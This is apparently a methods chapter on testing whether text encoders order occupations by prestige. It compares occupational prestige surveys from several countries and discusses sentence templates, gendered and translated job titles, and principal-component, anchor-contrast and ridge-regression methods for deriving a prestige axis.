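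SIOPS measures prestige, but its ratings are old. Krueger (2026) notes that Germany's SIOPS scores still rest mainly on surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s. Researchers have recoded the scores to fit newer lists of occupations but have not collected new ratings. Jobs that did not exist at the time of the surveys, such as web designer, take their scores from older categories.

### Recent surveys in Britain and Germany

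The British survey of prestige and social value from the first section is well suited to testing an encoder. Newlands and Lutz ran it in March 2022 through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting survey participants, with a sample that matched the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) describe the design in *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence*, where they also use the results to test GPT-4.

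The list contained 576 job titles plus four roles that are not jobs: unemployed, retiree, student and homemaker. A core list of 130 well-known titles has one from each minor group of the international classification of occupations, so it suits a smaller test that still covers the whole labour market. Participants scored titles on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers did not explain "prestige" or "social value", so that people would use their own understanding of the words.

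The slider allows finer answers than a nine-step scale, but that does not make them more accurate, since few people could say why a job deserves 63 and not 61. The survey's main advantage is that different people rated prestige and social value, so one rating could not influence the other. An encoder can therefore be compared with two independent sets of opinions about the same titles. If it matches both equally well, its axis may reflect a general sense that some jobs are better than others, and not prestige in particular.

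Germany has ratings from 2017 and 2018, which Krueger describes as the country's latest representative data. A sample of 9,011 people each rated their own occupation and five others, drawn at random from a list of 380, on a scale from 0 to 10. Excluding people's ratings of their own occupation, each occupation received nearly 120 ratings on average, more than most titles received in the US survey. But each person rated very few jobs, which makes it harder to tell a generous rater from one who happened to receive prestigious jobs.

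Krueger compared people's ratings of their own occupations with ratings from other people. Paramedics rated their occupation 5.9 on average, while other people rated it 7.8. Priests and other theologians rated theirs 6.2, while other people rated it 4.4. A prestige scale should use ratings from people outside the occupation.

### Does the ranking ever change?

The choice between surveys would hardly matter if all societies ranked jobs the same way. Treiman made a strong case in his 1977 book that they nearly do, and other sociologists later named the pattern the "Treiman constant". If it holds, a test can use American ratings for Romanian sentences, or ratings from 2012 for an encoder from 2026, without much loss.

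In *Is the "Treiman constant" actually constant?*, Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga tested whether prestige rankings stay constant by comparing two Spanish scales, from 1991 and 2013. Both surveys asked people to rate jobs as they thought society would. The rank correlation between the two scales was 0.73 across 66 broad job groups and 0.56 across 207 narrower ones.

Some jobs moved a very long way among the 207 groups:

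| Occupation | Rank in 1991 | Rank in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and senior government officials | 5 | 207 |
| Local government | 3 | 206 |
| Finance professionals | 18 | 80 |
| Building electricians | 144 | 54 |
| Care assistants (nursing) | 133 | 32 |
| Firefighters | 88 | 15 |

The second survey took place when Spanish unemployment had reached 26% and many people blamed politicians and bankers. The two political groups fell extremely far, but by the usual formula for rank correlation they account for only about an eighth of the disagreement. Removing them would raise the correlation only to about 0.60.

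Some of the remaining disagreement may not reflect a change of opinion. The two surveys used different classifications of occupations, which the researchers had to convert, and both contain sampling error. Error affects narrow groups more than broad ones because narrow groups average over fewer jobs. The figure of 0.56 therefore probably underestimates how stable Spanish opinion was. But error alone probably would not send politicians to the bottom while firefighters and several kinds of care worker rose together.

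Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga also found that the ranking of Spanish occupations by wages stayed very stable. This weakens one argument for the Treiman constant, which is that studies they cite found socioeconomic indexes to be as stable as prestige ratings. An index built from education and pay could stay the same while public opinion changed.

Differences between countries can be large too. Rescaled to 0–10, the American ratings are 6.6 for priests and 6.3 for paramedics. In Krueger's German figures, paramedics score more than three points above priests. Germans also rated elderly care workers (6.4) well above human resources experts (4.1), while Americans rated a human resources consultant slightly above a home-care aide for the elderly. These comparisons are rough because the job titles and survey questions differ. They also come from a list of the occupations where workers and outsiders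 disagreed most, which may include more unusual cases than a random selection would.

The constancy claim holds up best for broad differences. In Spain, most professional and technical occupations stayed near the top and unskilled ones near the bottom. Borrowed or older ratings are therefore safer for two lists of high- and low-prestige jobs, like Libovický's, than for a full ranking.

### American ratings after 2012

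The GSS does not seem to have collected new ratings since 2012. Lynn and colleagues still relied on the 1989 and 2012 ratings in 2024.

A newer American index from outside the GSS covers 1,029 occupations, including every job in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its developers report high reliability, and they matched their ratings to the GSS scores from 1989 and 2012, so an encoder can be compared with old and new ratings of similar jobs. The index very probably comes from *Occupational Prestige*, a February 2024 article in the journal Collabra Psychology that shares its main title with the encyclopedia entry.

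The newer index covers more occupations, and researchers can link it to O*NET's detailed information about what each job involves. The GSS, however, used face-to-face interviews with a broadly representative sample, and its procedure is documented in detail. Before replacing the GSS with the newer index, a researcher should check who the raters were and how many rated each job. Until then, the newer index is best used to repeat a test first run with the GSS.

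### Which scale to use

For English sentences about American jobs, the best starting point is the GSS standard score for individual titles. Repeating the test with the newer index can then show whether the result depends on the age of the ratings. For British job titles, the Newlands and Lutz survey is a better fit because it is more recent and was done in Britain. German and Spanish tests should use the German ratings from 2017–18 and the Spanish scale from 2013. Where a country has no recent survey, SIOPS can show whether an encoder gets the broad order right, but not whether the encoder reflects that country's opinions.

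Matching the survey's date to the encoder's training text is harder because that text was written over many years. If the encoder's correlations with an older and a newer survey are similar, the survey's date probably matters little. If they differ, it makes sense to examine the jobs whose ranks changed between the surveys before attributing the difference to the encoder.

The scale should also fit the research question. Someone studying respect for jobs needs direct ratings, plus a socioeconomic index to show how much of the ratings education and pay could explain. Someone studying whether encoders confuse prestige with usefulness needs the British survey, since it measured both. An auditor worried that a hiring tool favours people from well-paid jobs may do better with the ISEI or plain earnings than with any prestige scale.

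Researchers should choose the scale before seeing any results. Half a dozen somewhat different scales are available, and an encoder is likely to match one of them better than the others by luck.

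## Choosing the job titles and writing the sentences

A fair comparison between a survey and an encoder needs the same job titles in both, and sentences that don't impose their own ranking on the jobs.

### Keeping the survey's wording

The titles should come from the survey cards rather than from census categories. "Druggist" and "pharmacist" fall in the same census category, but Smith and Son list a mean rating of 5.8 for druggists and 6.7 for pharmacists. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since different people rated the two titles. But the titles also differ in tone, and an encoder gives them different vectors. Scoring both vectors against one category average could count a correct distinction as an error.

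Small edits to job titles also matter. Respondents rated "mayor of a large city" 7.2, one of the highest ratings in the survey. Libovický's list has "a mayor of a city", which also covers much smaller places. This does no harm when the test only sorts jobs into high and low prestige, but in a full ranking the sentence would be paired with the rating of a more prestigious job.

The job titles need some changes to fit grammatically into sentences. The titles on the cards have no articles, and the simplest solution is to store "a" or "an" with each title, as Libovický did. "Transit authority police" needs "officer" at the end. Capital letters should be made lowercase, except in names and abbreviations, and errors in the published list, such as "counter clerk in a auto parts store", should be corrected. It is safer to leave the titles otherwise unchanged.

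### Ambiguous, obsolete and unfamiliar titles

A few titles don't name a specific job. The meaning of "my own occupation" (5.4) depended on the respondent, and "manager" and "technician" are so broad that it is hard to say what people had in mind.

Other titles have two meanings, and the encoder may represent the wrong one. In the survey, "word processor" (4.2) meant a typist, but in most recent text it means software. "Minister" (6.3) meant a member of the clergy, but in British writing it often means a politician. Both titles are best left out. "Tree surgeon" (4.0) should stay, because respondents evidently did not confuse it with "surgeon" (7.7), so an encoder that ranks it near the top has made a real error.

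Obsolete titles are harder to judge. Respondents gave "soda jerk", an old name for someone who serves drinks at a soda fountain, a rating of 2.3. They gave a delicatessen counter clerk, in the same census category, a 3.5. The word "jerk" may have lowered the rating, and it could have the same effect on an encoder, so agreement on such a title is weak evidence about the standing of the work.

The share of people in the survey who did not rate a title is a direct measure of how unfamiliar it is. It was 23.7% for "skycap", 21.6% for "lathe operator" and 19.1% for "logistics planner". Smith and Son name 13 titles that more than 15% of people left unrated. Twelve of them have mean ratings between 3.6 and 4.2, and "logistics planner" has 5.0. People may rate jobs they barely know a little below the middle of the scale, or these jobs, most of them manual, may have landed there anyway. Dropping them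 removes nothing from the two ends of the scale. A reasonable rule is to run the test with and without them, and to fix the list of exclusions before looking at any scores.

### Covering the whole scale

It is safest to use every title that passes these checks. Embedding a few hundred more short sentences takes very little compute, and the full set includes the jobs in the middle of the scale, which are the hardest to rank correctly.

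If a smaller set is necessary, it is better to draw equal numbers of titles from each step of the ladder than to sample at random. Fewer than a dozen of the 860 titles have a mean rating of 7.0 or higher, so a random sample of 60 would contain less than one of them on average. It also helps to mix fields within each step, so that the 4s include both office and manual jobs. A sample drawn this way has a larger share of jobs at the extremes than the full list does, which tends to raise the correlation, so results from the two are not comparable.

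In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated a gender-bias test with 100 random subsets of its long list of occupations, each a tenth of the full list. The scores of three language models overlapped so much that the models' ranking depended on which occupations were chosen.

Near-duplicate titles are another problem. The survey includes a college professor and six professors of particular subjects, all rated between 6.3 and 7.2. An encoder will put them close together, so ranking professors correctly counts as seven successes when it is closer to one. Keeping one title from each group of near-duplicates avoids this.

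### Gendered titles

American respondents seem to have paid little attention to the gender of a title. Waiters and waitresses both got 3.6, automobile repairmen and repairwomen both got 4.6, and actors (5.7) scored only slightly higher than actresses (5.5). Massage therapists got 4.3, well above masseurs (3.6) and masseuses (3.7), but that title also contains the word "therapist".

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) inserted pairs such as "man" and "woman" into otherwise identical sentences, many of them about jobs. In all six models, a linear rule separated the two versions almost perfectly using the model's internal vectors. A gendered job title could therefore move a job along an axis for reasons unrelated to its prestige.

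The clearest evidence on job titles comes from German, where most titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter tested 39 such pairs in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They used five multilingual embedding models to compare each title with the descriptions of 1,286 official occupations and list the five closest. Depending on the model and the descriptions, the two lists differed in at least one occupation for 54–82% of the pairs. In one example, the list for "Autor" (a male author) included composer and publishing manager, while the list for "Autorin" (a female author) included editor and notary.

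That range overstates the problem, because one different suggestion out of five is enough to count. The test also lacked a comparison with other small wording changes, such as replacing a masculine title with a synonym. A more practical measure is whether the correct occupation appeared among the five suggestions. In the most uneven setting for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, it appeared for 72% of feminine titles and 54% of masculine ones, a difference of seven titles across 39 pairs. Three of the other four models had gaps below 10 percentage points that changed direction between settings, which looks more like noise than bias.

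In English, a gender-neutral title is preferable when the survey rated one, so "police officer" (5.9) can replace "policeman" (6.0). "Used car salesman" has no rated alternative and has to stay, but the researcher can also embed "used car salesperson" and report how much the score changes. In German, it makes sense to embed the masculine and feminine forms of every title, average the two vectors and report the typical gap between them.

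### What averaging over templates does

Libovický averaged seven sentences per job so that the quirks of individual wordings would cancel out. To see how far this works, split the vector for job j in template t into four parts:

v(j, t) = c + a(j) + b(t) + d(j, t)

Here c is common to all the sentences, a(j) is what the job contributes in any sentence, and b(t) is what the template contributes with any job. The interaction, d(j, t), is what is specific to job j in template t. The formula has the same form as the earlier model of survey ratings, with templates in place of raters. It assumes nothing about how encoders work, since the interaction includes whatever the other terms don't account for.

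Now compare two jobs, j and k, in the same template:

v(j, t) − v(k, t) = [a(j) − a(k)] + [d(j, t) − d(k, t)]

The common part and the template part have both cancelled. They also cancel in a principal component, because that calculation starts by subtracting the average vector. So the words "is considered prestigious" can affect the ranking only if they move some jobs' vectors differently from others.

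Some invented projection scores show the difference:

| Job | Neutral template | Prestige template, no interaction | Prestige template, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Electrician | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Janitor | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In the third column, the wording adds 3 points to every job's score, so the ranking and the gaps between jobs stay the same. In the last column, the wording also widens the gaps.

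Averaging over T templates leaves a(j) plus the average of the interactions. If the interactions are unrelated to one another, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so seven templates reduce it to about 38% of the typical size of a single interaction. But templates that mean nearly the same thing probably have similar interactions. If the interactions correlate at 0.5, seven templates reduce the average only to about 76%, and adding more templates would not bring it below 71%.

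Averaging removes what is peculiar to each sentence and keeps what the sentences share. Libovický's seven templates share the claim that the job is prestigious. If p(j) is the typical effect of that claim on the vector for job j, the average vector contains a(j) + p(j), and the high accuracies reported in 2023 could come from either term.

Libovický reasoned that wording the sentences in terms of prestige makes the main direction capture prestige. This may be true, but only if p(j) is large, and no one appears to have measured p(j) for jobs, on the 2023 encoders or on newer ones.

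Interactions were far from negligible in a different kind of model, text encoders trained to match captions with images. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measures how each concept's vector in these encoders changes when "not" comes before the concept. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with one another. If they were about equally long, roughly 62% of their squared length was common to all the concepts and 38% was specific to each one.

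### How the length of a title can look like prestige

An interaction can also arise for a reason unrelated to prestige, such as the length of the job title. In the older method of averaging word vectors, "prestigious" makes up a sixth of the average for "Being a surgeon is considered prestigious", but only an eleventh for "Being a cattle killer in a slaughtering plant is considered prestigious". The vector for the surgeon sentence ends up closer to "prestigious" just because the title is shorter.

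This is a risk with Libovický's lists. Fourteen of the 30 high-prestige titles are a single word, compared with four of the 30 low-prestige ones. Guessing that every one-word title is prestigious and every longer one is not would sort 40 of the 60 jobs correctly. Sentence encoders do more than average word vectors, but many still average token vectors in their last step, so a weaker version of the effect is plausible.

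### Why neutral templates are needed

A neutral template such as "They work as [JOB]" includes the job title without describing the job's prestige. Averaging over neutral templates gives a(j) without p(j). If the resulting axis matches the survey about as well as the axis from prestige templates, the ordering comes from the job titles. If it matches much less well, either the encoder orders jobs by prestige mainly when the sentence mentions prestige, or the prestige wording introduced an artefact such as the effect of title length.

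The researcher can also estimate p(j) by subtracting each job's average neutral vector from its average prestige vector, then subtracting the mean of these differences across all jobs. The result shows how the effect of the prestige wording varies by job, such as whether it shifts the vectors for surgeons and dishwashers differently. It is approximate because the neutral sentences will have small interactions of their own.

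### Low-prestige and negated templates

Averaging a job's scores for "Being [JOB] has high prestige" and "Being [JOB] has low prestige" can remove the effect of the prestige wording. If the two wordings have exactly opposite effects on the job's score, the average is a(j), and half the difference is p(j).

Mixing "high prestige" and "low prestige" sentences may not produce a neutral set. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that text encoders are insensitive to both negation and antonyms. If an encoder treats the two phrases as nearly the same, p(j) has the same sign in both kinds of sentence, and averaging does not remove it.

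The field's definition of similarity may be part of the cause. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition rests mainly on topic, and a sentence and its negation share a topic. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is only one pair of long sentences, and "not" should carry more weight in a template of seven or eight words.

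Low-prestige and negated templates are still useful as diagnostics if the researcher keeps them separate. Suppose the prestige wording works because "being a surgeon is considered prestigious" is true and the same sentence about dishwashers is false. Negating both sentences swaps which one is true, so p(j) should change sign. If it doesn't, the encoder is probably responding to the word "prestige" rather than the sentence's meaning.

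### How much wording has changed other results

Most of the evidence on templates comes from tests of gender and racial bias. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced "semantically bleached" templates such as "This is [WORD]", meant to add as little meaning as possible. One test measured whether encoders associate competence more with men's names than with women's. For BERT, an early language model, the effect was −0.81 standard deviations with the bare words, 0.39 with bleached sentences and 1.17 with sentences such as "[NAME] is an engineer". Only the last effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. May and colleagues suggest that bleached templates may interact with the words inserted into them.

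*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares nine bleached templates by using each to measure gender bias in 20 random sets of ten professions. The ranking of the sets by bias often changed with the template. "There is the [WORD]" and "The [WORD] is there" use the same words, yet their results had a slight negative correlation. But small random sets may not differ much in bias, in which case noise alone would keep the correlations low.

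In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited published templates without changing their meaning. Of 40 edited templates for sentiment analysis, 13 led to a different conclusion about gender bias. In another test, a model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men when the template was "[PERSON] is [TRAIT]". Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the figure to 6%. Selvam and colleagues found that negating the verbs in their test cut one model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its rank relative to another model.

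These results are from older models, and a prestige ranking is probably less fragile. A bias score is often a small difference between two nearly identical sentences, so a slight shift can reverse it. The difference between a surgeon and a dishwasher is much larger, but the gaps between jobs in the crowded middle of the scale are also small.

Recent work is more reassuring, though none of it concerns prestige in sentence encoders:

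- Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, repeated two earlier studies with a statistical model that allows for differences between templates and between words. The direction of bias stayed the same throughout. The score for mostly female professions shrank from −1.18 to −0.83, while the score for mostly male ones barely moved (0.99 to 1.00).
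- *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) describes a bias detector with an accuracy measure (AUC) of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the subjects of some sentences lowered it to 0.84, and putting others in the passive raised it to 0.91.
- *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tests how current chatbots rate places on subjective qualities. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer, in one case from 10% to 61%. An encoder can't refuse, so this problem doesn't arise.
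- *PTEB* (2025) is the most relevant, because it tests embedding models. When a language model paraphrased the input texts, average scores fell on 18 of 20 standard datasets.

Encoders do react to wording, then, but broad findings often survive it.

### Grammar and translation

A template should suit every title on the list. "They work as" is natural before "a plumber" but awkward before "a landlord" or "a member of the board of directors". This awkwardness is a kind of interaction between template and title, and it can be large. For BERT, Shrestha and colleagues found that "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 on a measure of how unexpected a sentence is, while "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. They gave the more natural sentences more weight. For prestige, it is simpler to vary the grammar of the templates, so that a title that fits badly in one fits well in another.

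The templates should also describe situations that are equally plausible for every job. "[JOB] was waiting for the bus" hints at income, and "The letter came from [JOB]" is more plausible for a lawyer than a janitor.

Libovický machine-translated complete sentences, so the system could have translated the same title differently in different templates. The average for that title would then mix two job titles. Counting the distinct translations of each title would show whether this happened. Libovický also used one family of translation systems for ten languages and another for German and Russian, so some differences between languages may come from the translation systems.

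Translation can also bring gender back in. English "a nurse" and "a surgeon" are neutral, but a system translating them into German or Spanish usually has to choose a masculine or feminine form, and it may follow stereotypes. "This person works as [JOB]" is clearer than a sentence with "they", because German "Sie arbeiten" can mean either "they work" or a polite "you work".

It is best to avoid translating the job titles. The German survey of 2017–18 has German titles with German ratings, so only the templates need translating, and a fluent speaker can check 20 of those in a few minutes. That check is worth doing even with good language models, because when people rated the paraphrases in *PTEB*, only 84% of the French pairs were similar enough in meaning to pass.

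### A set of templates

These eight neutral templates place the job in different grammatical positions:

- They work as [JOB].
- This person is [JOB].
- They have a job as [JOB].
- My cousin is [JOB].
- The photo shows [JOB].
- We met [JOB] yesterday.
- The story is about [JOB].
- [JOB] walked past the window.

The next twelve sentences come in matched groups. Those in the first column are from Libovický, which allows a comparison with the 2023 results, and the other columns change their wording as little as possible.

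| High prestige | Low prestige | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Being [JOB] has high prestige. | Being [JOB] has low prestige. | Being [JOB] does not have high prestige. |
| Working as [JOB] is highly regarded. | Working as [JOB] is poorly regarded. | Working as [JOB] is not highly regarded. |
| Working as [JOB] is seen as a symbol of success. | Working as [JOB] is seen as a symbol of failure. | Working as [JOB] is not seen as a symbol of success. |
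| It is prestigious to work as [JOB]. | It is demeaning to work as [JOB]. | It is not prestigious to work as [JOB]. |

Combining the 860 titles with the 20 templates makes 17,200 sentences. The main result should come from the neutral set, and each of the other sets needs its own average and axis. Some recent encoders also accept an instruction before the text. This instruction acts as part of the template, so it should be the same for every sentence, and it should not mention prestige because that would defeat the purpose of the neutral set.

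A single correlation from the averaged vectors would hide how much the results vary between templates. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses two checks that are easy to apply here. One is to leave out each template in turn and see how much the result changes. The other is to draw a random set of templates many times, allowing repeats within a set, and recompute the result each time to get a range. If leaving out "My cousin is [JOB]" changes the correlation from 0.7 to 0.5, the encoder's ranking depends too much on one sentence to support any conclusion about prestige.

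## Computing a prestige axis from the embeddings

Averaging over the templates leaves one vector for each job. The three main ways to get a ranking from these vectors need different amounts of outside information. A match with the survey shows more about the encoder when the axis needs less of this information.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What a match with the survey supports |
|---|---|---|
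| First principal component | Nothing beyond the job vectors | Prestige is prominent among these vectors |
| Contrast of poles | Sentences describing high and low prestige | The jobs line up between the two descriptions |
| Supervised fit | Survey ratings for some of the jobs | The ordering is present somewhere in the vectors |

### Four jobs with two numbers each

Suppose an encoder gave four jobs these invented vectors. The first number separates hospital work from work with machines, and the second separates high-prestige jobs from low-prestige ones.

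| Job | Vector | Score on first component | Score on high–low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Hospital attendant | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Aeronautical engineer | (−3, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| Machine oiler | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is (1, 0). It accounts for 90% of the variance but does not capture prestige at all, since it gives the surgeon and the hospital attendant the same score.

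Subtracting the average embedding of the low-prestige jobs from that of the high-prestige jobs gives a prestige axis. The surgeon and the engineer average (0, 1), and the attendant and the oiler average (0, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). Projecting the embeddings onto this direction puts both high-prestige jobs above both low-prestige ones.

This works only because each pole contains one hospital job and one machine job. If the high-prestige pole contained only the surgeon and the low-prestige pole only the machine oiler, the difference would be (6, 2), which points mostly towards hospitals. The hospital attendant would then score 2.5 and the aeronautical engineer −2.5.

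The balanced contrast also has an unfair advantage, because it is used to rank the same jobs that define it. A fair test has to build the poles from something other than those jobs, or score the axis on different jobs.

### The first principal component

Write vⱼ for the average vector of job j, and n for the number of jobs. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the mean job vector, m = (1/n) Σ vⱼ.
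2. Centre the vectors by subtracting the mean from each: xⱼ = vⱼ − m.
3. Find the direction u of length 1 that makes the variance, (1/n) Σ (u·xⱼ)², as large as possible.
4. Decide which end of u is the high-prestige end.
5. Give each job the projection score u·xⱼ.

For step 3, standard software can compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ and its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and here its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is the share of variance that the component accounts for. Researchers should report this share, because the main direction can account for 40% of the variance or only 6%.

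For step 4, it is better to set the axis's sign by naming two jobs in advance, such as surgeon and dishwasher, pointing the axis from the dishwasher to the surgeon, and leaving both out of the scoring. The same rule should apply to every encoder and language, and any negative correlation should be reported. Choosing whichever sign agrees better with the survey would make a negative correlation impossible. With 60 jobs, that choice alone would give a meaningless axis an average correlation of about 0.10.

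A component can also be unstable. If the first two components account for nearly the same share of variance, dropping a few jobs may swap or blend them. A simple check is to recompute the component on random halves of the job list and compare the resulting axes by cosine, ignoring sign. If the cosine is often low, the first component depends on which jobs are in the list as well as on the encoder.

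Prestige may still be in the vectors when the first component doesn't match the survey. In the four-job example, prestige is the second component. But choosing the component that best matches the survey is a mild form of fitting to the ratings. With 60 jobs, the best of ten meaningless components would typically correlate with the survey at about 0.24, so researchers who search this way should report how many components they tried.

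Field of work is quite plausibly the largest source of difference between job vectors. In *occ2vec*, Mühlbach built vectors of 1,024 numbers for 873 occupations from the text of the O*NET database and compressed them to two dimensions for plotting. The occupations clustered by major occupational group and by educational requirements. These vectors drew on long descriptions of tasks and skills, so vectors for sentences that only name the job may differ. Still, the plots suggest that both field and schooling account for a good deal of the difference between job vectors.

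The wording of the sentences can change which component comes first. Suppose prestige wording multiplied the second number in the example by four, so that the surgeon moved to (3, 4) and the oiler to (−3, −4). The variance along the second number would rise to 16, and the first component would match prestige perfectly, even though the job titles had not changed. A list with only very high and very low jobs has a similar effect, and Libovický's test used both prestige wording and a list of this kind.

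### A contrast between two poles

A researcher can instead describe the two ends of the scale in words. Let h₁, …, h_H be the vectors of sentences describing high prestige and l₁, …, l_L those of sentences describing low prestige. These are the anchors. The axis is the difference between their averages:

u = (1/H) Σ hᵢ − (1/L) Σ lₖ

The score of job j is u·vⱼ / |u|, where |u| is the length of u. The axis points from low to high prestige, so a higher score indicates higher estimated prestige.

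Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested the method on GloVe word vectors. For size, they averaged the nine lines that run from "small", "little" or "tiny" to "large", "big" or "huge". This gives the same axis as subtracting the average vector of the first three words from that of the last three. They projected the names of animals and other things onto the axis and compared the scores with people's ratings. They did this for 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals and size.

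The axis needed both poles. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47 with both poles and 0.06 with only one. Using the better pole for each combination still gave a lower correlation than using both, and measuring each item's distance from one pole worked even worse.

The four jobs show why using only one pole can fail. Suppose the phrase "a prestigious job" had the vector (2, 1), because texts about prestigious jobs often mention doctors. Its dot product would be 5 with the hospital attendant and −5 with the aeronautical engineer. Subtracting a second pole removes whatever the two descriptions share, so if "a low-prestige job" had the vector (2, −1), the result would be (0, 2), which no longer leans towards hospitals.

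Scoring occupations by their similarity to one target phrase remains popular because it is simple. Mühlbach embeds a written definition of a characteristic, such as charisma, and scores each occupation by its cosine similarity to that definition. Mühlbach then standardises the scores, which makes them easier to read without changing the ranking. For prestige, this method is worth running only as a comparison with the full contrast.

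### Choosing the anchor sentences

The anchors define what the axis measures, so they should match what the survey asked about, which for the GSS is social standing. Sentences about salaries or degrees would test a different question, and sentences that name jobs would bring in those jobs' fields. Each high sentence should have a low partner with nearly the same wording:

| High | Low |
|---|---|
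| This job has high social standing. | This job has low social standing. |
| People look up to anyone who does this work. | People look down on anyone who does this work. |
| Most parents would be proud to see their child in this job. | Most parents would be ashamed to see their child in this job. |
| The work earns a lot of respect. | The work earns very little respect. |

Everyday wording may work better than formal labels. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) used an encoder to rate written survey answers by comparing each with five anchor statements. Statements in natural, first-person language beat formal survey jargon by 29 percentage points, but the pilot had only 17 cases, so the difference was five answers.

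Different anchor pairs should give similar directions, but their similarity is easy to overestimate. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the word-vector study, compared each of the nine lines for a property with the average of the other eight. The mean cosine was 0.53, against 0.10 for lines from different properties. But every line shares an end word with four of the other eight. With six unrelated words of equal vector length, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.43, so 0.53 is weak evidence that the lines agree.

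A fairer check uses pairs with no anchors in common. A researcher can compute the high–low difference for each row of the table above and compare the four differences by cosine. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) describes another check, which leaves out one anchor at a time and tests whether that anchor falls nearer its own end of an axis built from the rest. Sociologists are still working on the problem, and *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a new measure of how reliable a list of anchors is.

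Some anchor pairs may also lie further apart than others and so have more influence on the average. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* avoids this by rescaling each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging ten pairs. This is a sensible default for matched sentences unless an encoder gives both sentences in a pair almost the same vector, which can happen because encoders are often insensitive to antonyms. The remaining difference may then be mostly noise, which rescaling magnifies. It is better to replace such a pair before the test starts.

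If the contrast matches the survey and the first component doesn't, the encoder orders jobs by prestige between the two descriptions, but prestige isn't the main way the job vectors differ. If the contrast doesn't match the survey, the anchor descriptions may be poorly chosen, and the vectors could still contain the prestige ordering. Fitting an axis to the survey ratings tests whether they do.

### Fitting an axis to the ratings

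Let yⱼ be the survey score of job j. The simplest way to fit the scores is to choose weights w and a constant b that make w·xⱼ + b as close as possible to yⱼ. With 60 jobs and 768 numbers per vector, an exact fit is almost always possible, whatever the scores.

Erk and Apidianaki demonstrated this with ratings of animals, clothes, professions and other things, most of them in sets of about 50. An axis fitted to all the ratings matched them perfectly in every case. They then scrambled the ratings, so that each word had another word's score, and again got a perfect fit every time.

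Using more jobs helps, but not enough to make the fit to the training jobs meaningful. With all 860 GSS titles and 768 numbers per embedding, an ordinary least-squares fit to scrambled ratings would correlate with those ratings at about 0.95.

The usual remedy has two parts. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so that the fit minimises

Σ (yⱼ − b − w·xⱼ)² + λ|w|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. And the researcher tests the resulting axis only on jobs whose ratings played no part in the fit:

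1. Divide the jobs at random into ten groups, keeping near-duplicates such as the seven professors together.
2. Set one group aside and centre the other nine.
3. Choose λ by trying several values within those nine groups only.
4. Fit w and b to the nine groups and predict the scores of the jobs in the group set aside.
5. Repeat until every job has a prediction from a fit that did not use its rating.

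The comparison with the survey uses only these predictions. Choosing λ by its performance on the final predictions would make them depend on the ratings they are tested against.

When the penalty λ is very large, this method resembles the contrast of poles. The direction of w approaches Σ (yⱼ − ȳ) xⱼ, where ȳ is the average survey score, so jobs rated above average get positive weights and jobs rated below it get negative weights, in proportion to their distance from the average. A smaller λ lets the fit correct for other differences between high and low jobs, such as an imbalance of fields, but also makes it more likely to fit noise.

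The four-job example shows how a perfect fit can fail on new jobs. If high-prestige jobs score 1 and low-prestige jobs score −1, the smallest weights that fit the surgeon and the machine oiler exactly are (0.3, 0.1). These weights give the hospital attendant 0.8 and the aeronautical engineer −0.8, which is backwards. Fitting to the surgeon and the hospital attendant instead gives (0, 1), which correctly ranks the engineer above the oiler.

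That last result suggests a harder test, in which the researcher sets aside whole fields. With random groups, an encoder can do well just by placing an unseen job near others in its field, which gives it a similar score. If an axis fitted without any hospital jobs can rank them, then a similar direction orders jobs in different fields.

How well a fitted axis ranks unseen items depends heavily on how it is fitted. Erk and Apidianaki measured the share of word pairs that an axis put in the right order, where chance is 50%. For properties of objects, axes fitted to ratings alone scored 54% with GloVe and 51% with vectors from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Axes built only from anchor words scored 57–64%. The best method combined the two, with a penalty on the angle between the fitted axis and the anchor axis, and scored 69–80%. The combined method raised accuracy by an average of 27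 percentage points in the fifth of cases with the weakest anchor axes, but by under 2 points in the fifth with the strongest.

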